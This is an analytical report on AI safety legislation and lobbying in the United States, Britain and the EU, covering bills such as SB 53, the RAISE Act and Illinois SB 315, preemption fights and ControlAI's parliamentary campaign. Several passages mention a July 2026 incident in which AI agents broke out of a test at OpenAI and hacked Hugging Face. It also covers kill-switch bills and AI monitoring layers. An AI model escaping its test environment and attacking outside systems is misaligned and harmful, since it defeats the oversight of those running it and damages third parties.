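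Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. That can't have been his whole reason, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The more obvious difference between the bills is how much they demanded of developers. Newsom had heard from companies, investors and senior members of his own party, and the message doesn't show who persuaded him.

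After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a narrower bill in progress, SB 53, and in July he rewrote it along these lines. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, and Secure AI joined them. The new bill contained no general duty to prevent disasters and no shutdown requirement, and a plan for outside audits was dropped before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

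Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill built on advice he had commissioned, so the defeat of SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 to pass. But SB 53 asked for little that was new. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the largest developers had already promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The law made that promise legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

### New York passes a strong bill and signs a weaker one

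New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed went further than SB 53 because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

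New York governors often sign a bill only once the legislature's leaders have agreed to amend it later. Kathy Hochul used this power to ask for a text close to California's, and the sponsors bargained with her until December. They gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models and accepted lower maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

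This is close to what Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. Legislators publicly voted for the strong version by large majorities, and private talks then removed most of its strength. The talks left little record of who asked for which change, so it is hard to tell industry pressure from Hochul's own wish to match California. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, while the bill was still on Hochul's desk. Hochul signed the bill despite any hope the super PAC may have had of preventing it.

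### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the two earlier laws and then restored the outside audit that California had dropped. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to CBS News. (New York's law requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, Dougherty reports.)

According to CBS News, later amendments to the bill addressed concerns raised by Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit must include and how to protect company secrets. A safety group and a developer thus both influenced the audit clause. TechNet opposed the clause but did not get it removed.

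Legislators also postponed the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that from January 2027 developers must file basic disclosures about their ownership and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirements for safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower channels and audits begin a year later. Congress therefore has until 2028 to override the main duties before any company has to obey them.

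Fines can reach $3 million per violation, at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company subject to the heaviest duties. An attorney general who found many violations could seek a larger total, but the audit is likely to hurt the biggest developers mainly through what it reveals.

Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market. A company is unlikely to write one safety plan for these states and another for the rest of the country, so the three laws together work somewhat like a national rule.

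California took up outside checks again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court, while AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bills that Newsom signed, and Gizmodo called them "industry-approved" in a headline. The companies may have backed them because an audit is worth little unless somebody decides who is fit to carry it out, but they also have an interest in who makes that decision.

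| Bill | Result | What it lost on the way | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | New state agency, perjury charges, many lawsuits before harm | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Signed, 2025 | Outside audits | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, 2025 | Ban on releasing dangerous models, largest fines | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports, oversight office |
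| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, 2026 | A year's head start | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports, annual audits |

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a plan that would have left these laws with little effect. In May the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the special rules for budget bills.

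The opponents had little in common except a state law, or the hope of one, that they wanted to protect.

| Opponents | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and some 260 state legislators | Power to make and enforce their own rules |
| Child-safety groups and parents | State rules on chatbots and social media |
| Musicians and actors | Laws against copying a performer's voice, such as Tennessee's of 2024 |
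| Conservative activists such as Steve Bannon | States' rights, and a check on large technology companies |
| AI safety groups | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was yet law |

The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a large music industry. The Associated Press, in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), called her instrumental in thwarting the moratorium. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption would not have covered laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety groups and conservatives objected that this would let companies challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying that the clause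 could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the clause was doomed once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted against the clause, the alliance needed to win over only four Republicans to defeat it. That is a much smaller achievement than persuading 99 senators, but still a considerable one against the president's party and most of the industry.

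AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit. They lobbied, signed letters and helped to inform other opponents, but Blackburn's explanation concerned children, artists and conservatives, not catastrophic risk. She reversed her position within about a day of the objections, which suggests that the groups closest to her own causes mattered most. Safety groups still gained a great deal from the vote, because it left states free to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

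### Preemption comes back

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Weigel described Republicans as openly split. Greene defended states' rights, and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that the president was listening to the technology industry instead of religious voters, workers and parents. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban. NOTUS (2026) attributed both of that year's failures to bipartisan opposition.

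On 11 December Trump also signed the executive order, which threatened states with lawsuits over their AI laws and the loss of broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* noted that by May the Commerce Department had still not published its list of "onerous" state laws, which was due within 90 days.

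The order's supporters could cite Colorado, which passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since the day he signed it, and Colorado had already delayed it once.

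The White House also changed its offer in a way that threatened the 2025 alliance. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online. The framework it sent to Congress in March 2026 would leave states free to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud and decide where data centres go. But under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Such a law would let the child-safety groups keep most of what they had fought for in 2025, while the AI safety groups would lose almost everything.

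Some allies still stayed with the safety advocates. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with a three-year freeze on some state AI laws. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejected the draft, although it left states free to regulate how employers use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation also rejected it, and its president, Brad Carson, called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze because they feared companies would use it in court to get other state measures struck down, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

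The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would limit how strict state rules could be. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. In eighteen months, the leading proposal in Congress had gone from a ten-year ban on state rules, with no federal safeguards, to a set of federal minimum standards.

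The last step probably owed more to voters than to lobbyists. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Trahan published her outline 16 days later, when she no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the next House. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not accepted the changes and Trahan was ready to go on without him. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill.

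### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveyed the bills that members of both parties put forward in response. One would make developers keep a way to shut down their systems. Another would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence". The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

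Few of these bills got far. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to speed up his AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, two weeks later. Because a single objection is enough, such defeats are very weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

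Longer negotiations failed too. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties still had no agreement. In the House, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but he had already said that Congress should not rush.

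Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, thought that disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That agreement had been enough in the Illinois legislature. The U.S. House science committee approved its share of the Obernolte–Trahan package in July, but the full House had not voted on any of it by mid-September.

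### The White House accord

The federal government's main response was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

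On paper this resembles the Illinois law, and on one point the accord goes further. SB 315 has the auditor check whether a developer followed its own plan, whereas the accord calls for an outsider to judge whether the controls work. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and doesn't say what an auditor must test. An Illinois auditor's full report will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, while an auditor under the accord reports to the company's own board.

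The wording is weak even for a voluntary pledge. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government pointed out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the word "will" only once, to promise regular meetings. He compared the accord to the more detailed voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

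Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

The accord could help advocates or hurt them. Six companies have publicly endorsed outside audits, so they will find it harder to tell a legislature that audits are unworkable. But opponents of a law can now offer the accord as an alternative. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) records both readings among those involved, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the accord only "a start" and Sacks announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but commits nobody to supporting them.

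### Why it was easier to block than to pass

Advocates won their biggest victory in Congress when defending existing policy, as one would expect from research on lobbying. In July 2025 they needed four Republican senators. In January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and since most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a safety law will again need four Republicans. But it must also pass the House and be signed by a president who has repeatedly rejected AI regulation. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and about 30 Republicans in the House.

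Blocking a bill also takes less agreement than passing one. Musicians, governors and AI safety groups could all oppose the moratorium without reading each other's proposals. To pass a law, they would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, who audits whom and whether people can sue. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, seems a natural ally because he wants AI companies to pay for the harm their agents do. But he also rejected any role for the companies in writing the rules, saying "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He might therefore not vote for a bill that Anthropic had helped to draft.

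Passing a law is easier in state legislatures than in Congress, but most state bills also fail. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, Broadband Breakfast reported. A governor's veto can undo years of work, and California's legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades.

The drawback of blocking a proposal is that its supporters can try again. Preemption returned in the defence bill, the executive order, the White House framework and the House draft, all within a year of the 99 to 1 vote. Each time, the groups had to reassemble the alliance and pay for another campaign. SB 53, by contrast, stays in force until opponents win a vote or a lawsuit to remove it.

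### Incidents, companies and ambitious sponsors

Perhaps the laws would have passed without advocates. Accidents might have forced legislators to act, companies might have allowed only the laws they liked, or politicians might have wanted a popular cause.

The timing is evidence against accidents being the main cause of this legislation. The Hugging Face attack came after California, New York and Illinois had enacted their laws, and after Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft with safety plans and audits. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was introduced in the same week as the news of the attack, but work on the bill had begun months before. In Illinois, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited earlier warnings: a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's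 decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. These may help explain why the vote was unanimous, but they don't explain why a bill with an audit clause was ready to be voted on.

Scandals can speed up bills that reformers have already written, as in 1938. In November 2026, reports about Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore company accused of helping to send restricted chips to China gave new momentum to several export-control bills, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

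Company support matches the results better. Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, which failed, while Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315 and the two Californian bills of 2026. But companies may endorse a bill because it is already mild or likely to pass, in which case their support does little to explain the result. Company opposition doesn't guarantee defeat either. New York's legislature passed the strong version of the RAISE Act despite company opposition, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

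The clearest losses all involved a governor or the president. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, and the White House helped stop Utah's HB 286, which a House committee had approved without dissent. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the position of the president's administration mattered more to lobbyists' chances than money did. Industry's best route may have been to lobby these few people rather than legislators, but most of what companies told them was private.

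Ambition explains much about which politicians took up AI safety. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, and Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, unseated a Utah state senator in a primary four months after the White House memo. They are the entrepreneurs in James Q. Wilson's theory, and they would not have picked the issue if they had expected to lose votes over it. But ambition does not explain why Wiener failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025, since he was presumably as ambitious in both years. Between the two bills he dropped the duties that the largest companies most disliked, and gained Anthropic's endorsement and a report that the governor had requested.

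Advocates probably had the most influence over what the bills said. Their groups sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and legislators in New York and Illinois then borrowed from the second. Fiefia said on a December panel that he plans to reintroduce his own bill in 2027, Keith reports, and Utah lawmakers are considering adding mandatory audits. None of the panel's three speakers, who came from a state legislature, the industry and a privacy group, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

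## How has AI advocacy fared in Britain and the European Union?

A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons rarely has to win over reluctant legislators the way American leaders do, because the government decides which bills get time for debate and its own MPs usually vote for them. Labour won a large majority in 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by October 2026 it had still not introduced a bill to create them. Advocates had by then recruited more than 100 parliamentarians, but most were backbenchers and peers with no say over the government's plans.

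### Briefing Parliament

ControlAI's backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The group began asking parliamentarians for meetings in September 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff usually go in pairs, explain why they think superintelligent AI could escape human control, and ask the politician to support a short public statement. The statement cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

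In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she had held over 150 meetings by February 2026. These included 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. MPs and staffers who saw the statement early on warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first few supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 people had signed, signatories began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less work. Baumgartner and colleagues saw something similar in Washington, where politicians join a cause once they notice others joining.

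By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures, from 93 members of the Westminster Parliament and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a colleague, is the most detailed assessment of the campaign. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff, and ControlAI commented on the draft. No independent evaluator seems to have checked the figures, although ControlAI names many of the signatories on its website.

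About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. Roughly 160 meetings therefore produced fewer than 80 signatures, so some 45 people must have signed by email or before their meeting. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues. It may also mean that signing was fairly easy.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. The comparison flatters ControlAI in two ways. It starts the clock in December 2024, three months after the first briefings, and it counts peers and devolved legislators, while some of the rival campaigns counted only MPs. The table below counts only MPs and starts ControlAI's clock in September 2024.

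| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Supported a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI comes last on this measure, but it had only about three people briefing British politicians, and few MPs had heard of its subject. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing 61% support before it began. The Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate law, persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

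PauseAI relies more on volunteers, who write to their own MPs, visit them and protest outside AI companies' offices. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises when it released a new model. Results from ControlAI's public tool for emailing politicians give a rough idea of what letters achieve. British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some of those emails probably also helped ControlAI get meetings, so their effect may be larger.

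### From a statement to a ban

The statement asks only for binding regulation, which Labour had already promised, while ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence altogether. García Martínez explains that the group moved on to prohibition once parliamentarians understood the problem. That is a sensible order for a campaign, but the 125 signatures do not show that all the signatories would vote for a ban.

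ControlAI also wrote legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, which he had drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. According to its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI had also prepared a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

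Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. ControlAI drafted the text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make it a crime, punishable by fines or prison, to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading the human authorities in charge. It would also restrict the work leading up to such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bill to a parallel effort in the US Congress.

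More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without the government's help, and few such bills become law. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

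The government turned down two other requests that month. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but a committee cannot make the government legislate. Between those dates, ministers rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports ControlAI's campaign. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The point about development and misuse elsewhere is a fair objection to relying on a national switch, but it does not address Clement-Jones's complaint that ministers lacked a clear legal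 power to order a shutdown even in Britain.

### Who gets to see ministers

Companies concentrated on ministers, who could introduce a government bill. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies. ControlAI had about one. At the science and technology department, which then led on AI policy, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined.

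Many of these meetings may have concerned investment or skills rather than safety rules, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The count also comes from allies of ControlAI, which had chosen to focus on backbenchers. But the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with officials and political advisers, which the government does not publish in the same way, so it probably understates industry's access.

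Safety advocates and industry sometimes ask ministers for the same thing. The autumn 2026 Budget provided more than £415 million for AI security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute and welcomed the funding, according to its *Budget Bytes*. Companies have little reason to object because taxpayers bear the cost.

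Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, wants the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a security threat and restrict it. She also wants more investment in British AI, as she told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* The Budget provided £140 million for this. Her first demand would be harder to grant because it could put ministers in conflict with the companies they want to attract.

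### The government's own clause

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Burnham's ministers disagreed about how far any rules should go and which risks to address. Four days later, on 12 October, they shifted their position slightly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whom Burnham had given a seat at the cabinet table, said the government would consider using the cyber security bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Until then, Britain had relied on non-binding principles and international declarations to deal with loss of control (House of Lords Library briefing).

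The British government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with further regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could come under the law because a British energy company or data centre used its model.

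Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, probably leaving Parliament a single day to examine them. Smith also worries that more regulation will slow British access to American models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

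The clause offered advocates some of the legal powers over developers that they wanted, but it was neither a ban nor a frontier AI law. As evidence of their influence, advocates can point out that Sobel had tried to amend the same bill seven months earlier. But the government had rejected the kill switch only five weeks before it tabled its own clause, and in those weeks it was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face, warnings from Anthropic's researchers and a run of cyberattacks. ControlAI probably helped MPs understand these events more quickly, but it's much less certain that the government would have done nothing without ControlAI.

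On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he asked companies to be open about risks and to work with the AI Security Institute. His language was much closer to ControlAI's than to the government's in September. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he also conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough. His requests to the companies were still voluntary, however.

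### What groups wanted from the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed binding rules in the AI Act in 2021, and the act became law in 2024. In 2020, the Commission had asked the public how to regulate AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the replies, from EU-based companies, trade associations, unions, research institutes and campaign groups.

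Every type of group was worried about AI to some extent and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as Tallberg and colleagues had predicted. The argument was therefore mostly about how strict the law should be, and a Commission that wanted a law could find some support from every type of group. However, these replies date from two years before ChatGPT, and companies may have accepted regulation more readily in a public consultation than in private meetings about a specific clause.

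### The duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft regulated AI according to its use. Software for sorting job applications would have been "high-risk" and subject to strict duties. The draft imposed no duties specific to general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute and other nonprofits wanted the law to cover these models directly, because a small firm that builds a product on another company's model can't inspect or fix that model. Large developers preferred to leave most of the responsibility with whoever put the model to a risky use. In 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken the draft.

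The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of models like the one behind it, and executives from more than 150 companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, protested that the AI Act would hurt Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two European start-ups, Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

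The three governments, which included those of the EU's two largest countries, failed to make the rules voluntary. The final deal, in December 2023, kept binding duties but made them lighter for most models. All developers must document their models, have a policy on copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for openly published models. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

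The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Developers got their own workshops with these experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, criticised as privileged access. In a setback for rights groups, the experts removed large-scale discrimination from later drafts' list of risks that developers must always assess.

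The final code, published in July 2025, kept four such risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Safety groups got much of what they cared about, while groups concerned with discrimination did not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they must show in another way that they do.

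### Delaying the high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The Commission argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards they needed were late. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had urged it to drop the package, which they saw as an attack on digital rights.

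The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Provision | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

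Companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months instead of two years. The approaching deadline helped them, because voting against the delay would have let the duties apply before the standards existed, and opponents could not propose a later vote. The late standards were a real problem, but companies supply many of the experts who write them, so it is hard to separate this reason for the delay from industry pressure.

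The delay hurt job and loan applicants most, since the postponed duties were meant to protect them from unfair or faulty software. It did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The combination of new bans and delayed duties resembles the deal that the White House offered American child-safety groups, in which children got protection while other rules were weakened.

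### Average and total spending

In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl added up the lobbying costs that technology companies and their trade associations had declared in the EU's Transparency Register. The total was €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta alone declared €10 million. The figures cover all the companies' lobbying, on subjects from advertising to taxes, so nobody can say how much concerned AI.

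*David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) helps to interpret such totals. It uses the register to compare businesses and civil-society groups that lobbied in an earlier dispute over privacy, mainly around the EU's data protection law of 2018. The average business had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil-society group, but businesses had vastly more in total because there were so many of them. They were also better connected, both to each other and to other organisations.

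Suppose 200 businesses spend €330,000 each and 20 civil-society groups spend €300,000 each. The average business spends only 10% more than the average group, but businesses spend €66 million in total and the groups spend €6 million. A reader who saw only the averages would think the two sides were nearly even, while a busy official would hear from ten businesses for each civil-society group. The totals can mislead too, because the 200 businesses may want different things.

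The register has other weaknesses. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) report in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* that disclosure was mostly voluntary, with little oversight, and that it is hard to find out which law or which member of the European Parliament a group was targeting. To fill this gap, they used language models to compare lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches and proposed amendments from 2014 to 2019, then checked the matches against who had retweeted whom. Given one pair with a retweet link and one without, their best method ranked the linked pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A match means only that a politician and a lobby group held similar views, and the politician may have held them first.

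### What differs from the United States

In the US Senate, Marsha Blackburn could abandon a deal with her own party's committee chairman and help defeat a proposal the president wanted. A British MP who repeatedly defies the party risks never becoming a minister, or even being expelled from the parliamentary party. MPs can sign a statement without that risk, which is partly why signatures are a poor guide to votes. Party discipline also makes it easier to pass a law once the prime minister wants it. An American safety bill needs 60 senators and the president's signature, while Burnham's ministers could add sweeping powers to a bill in its final stages.

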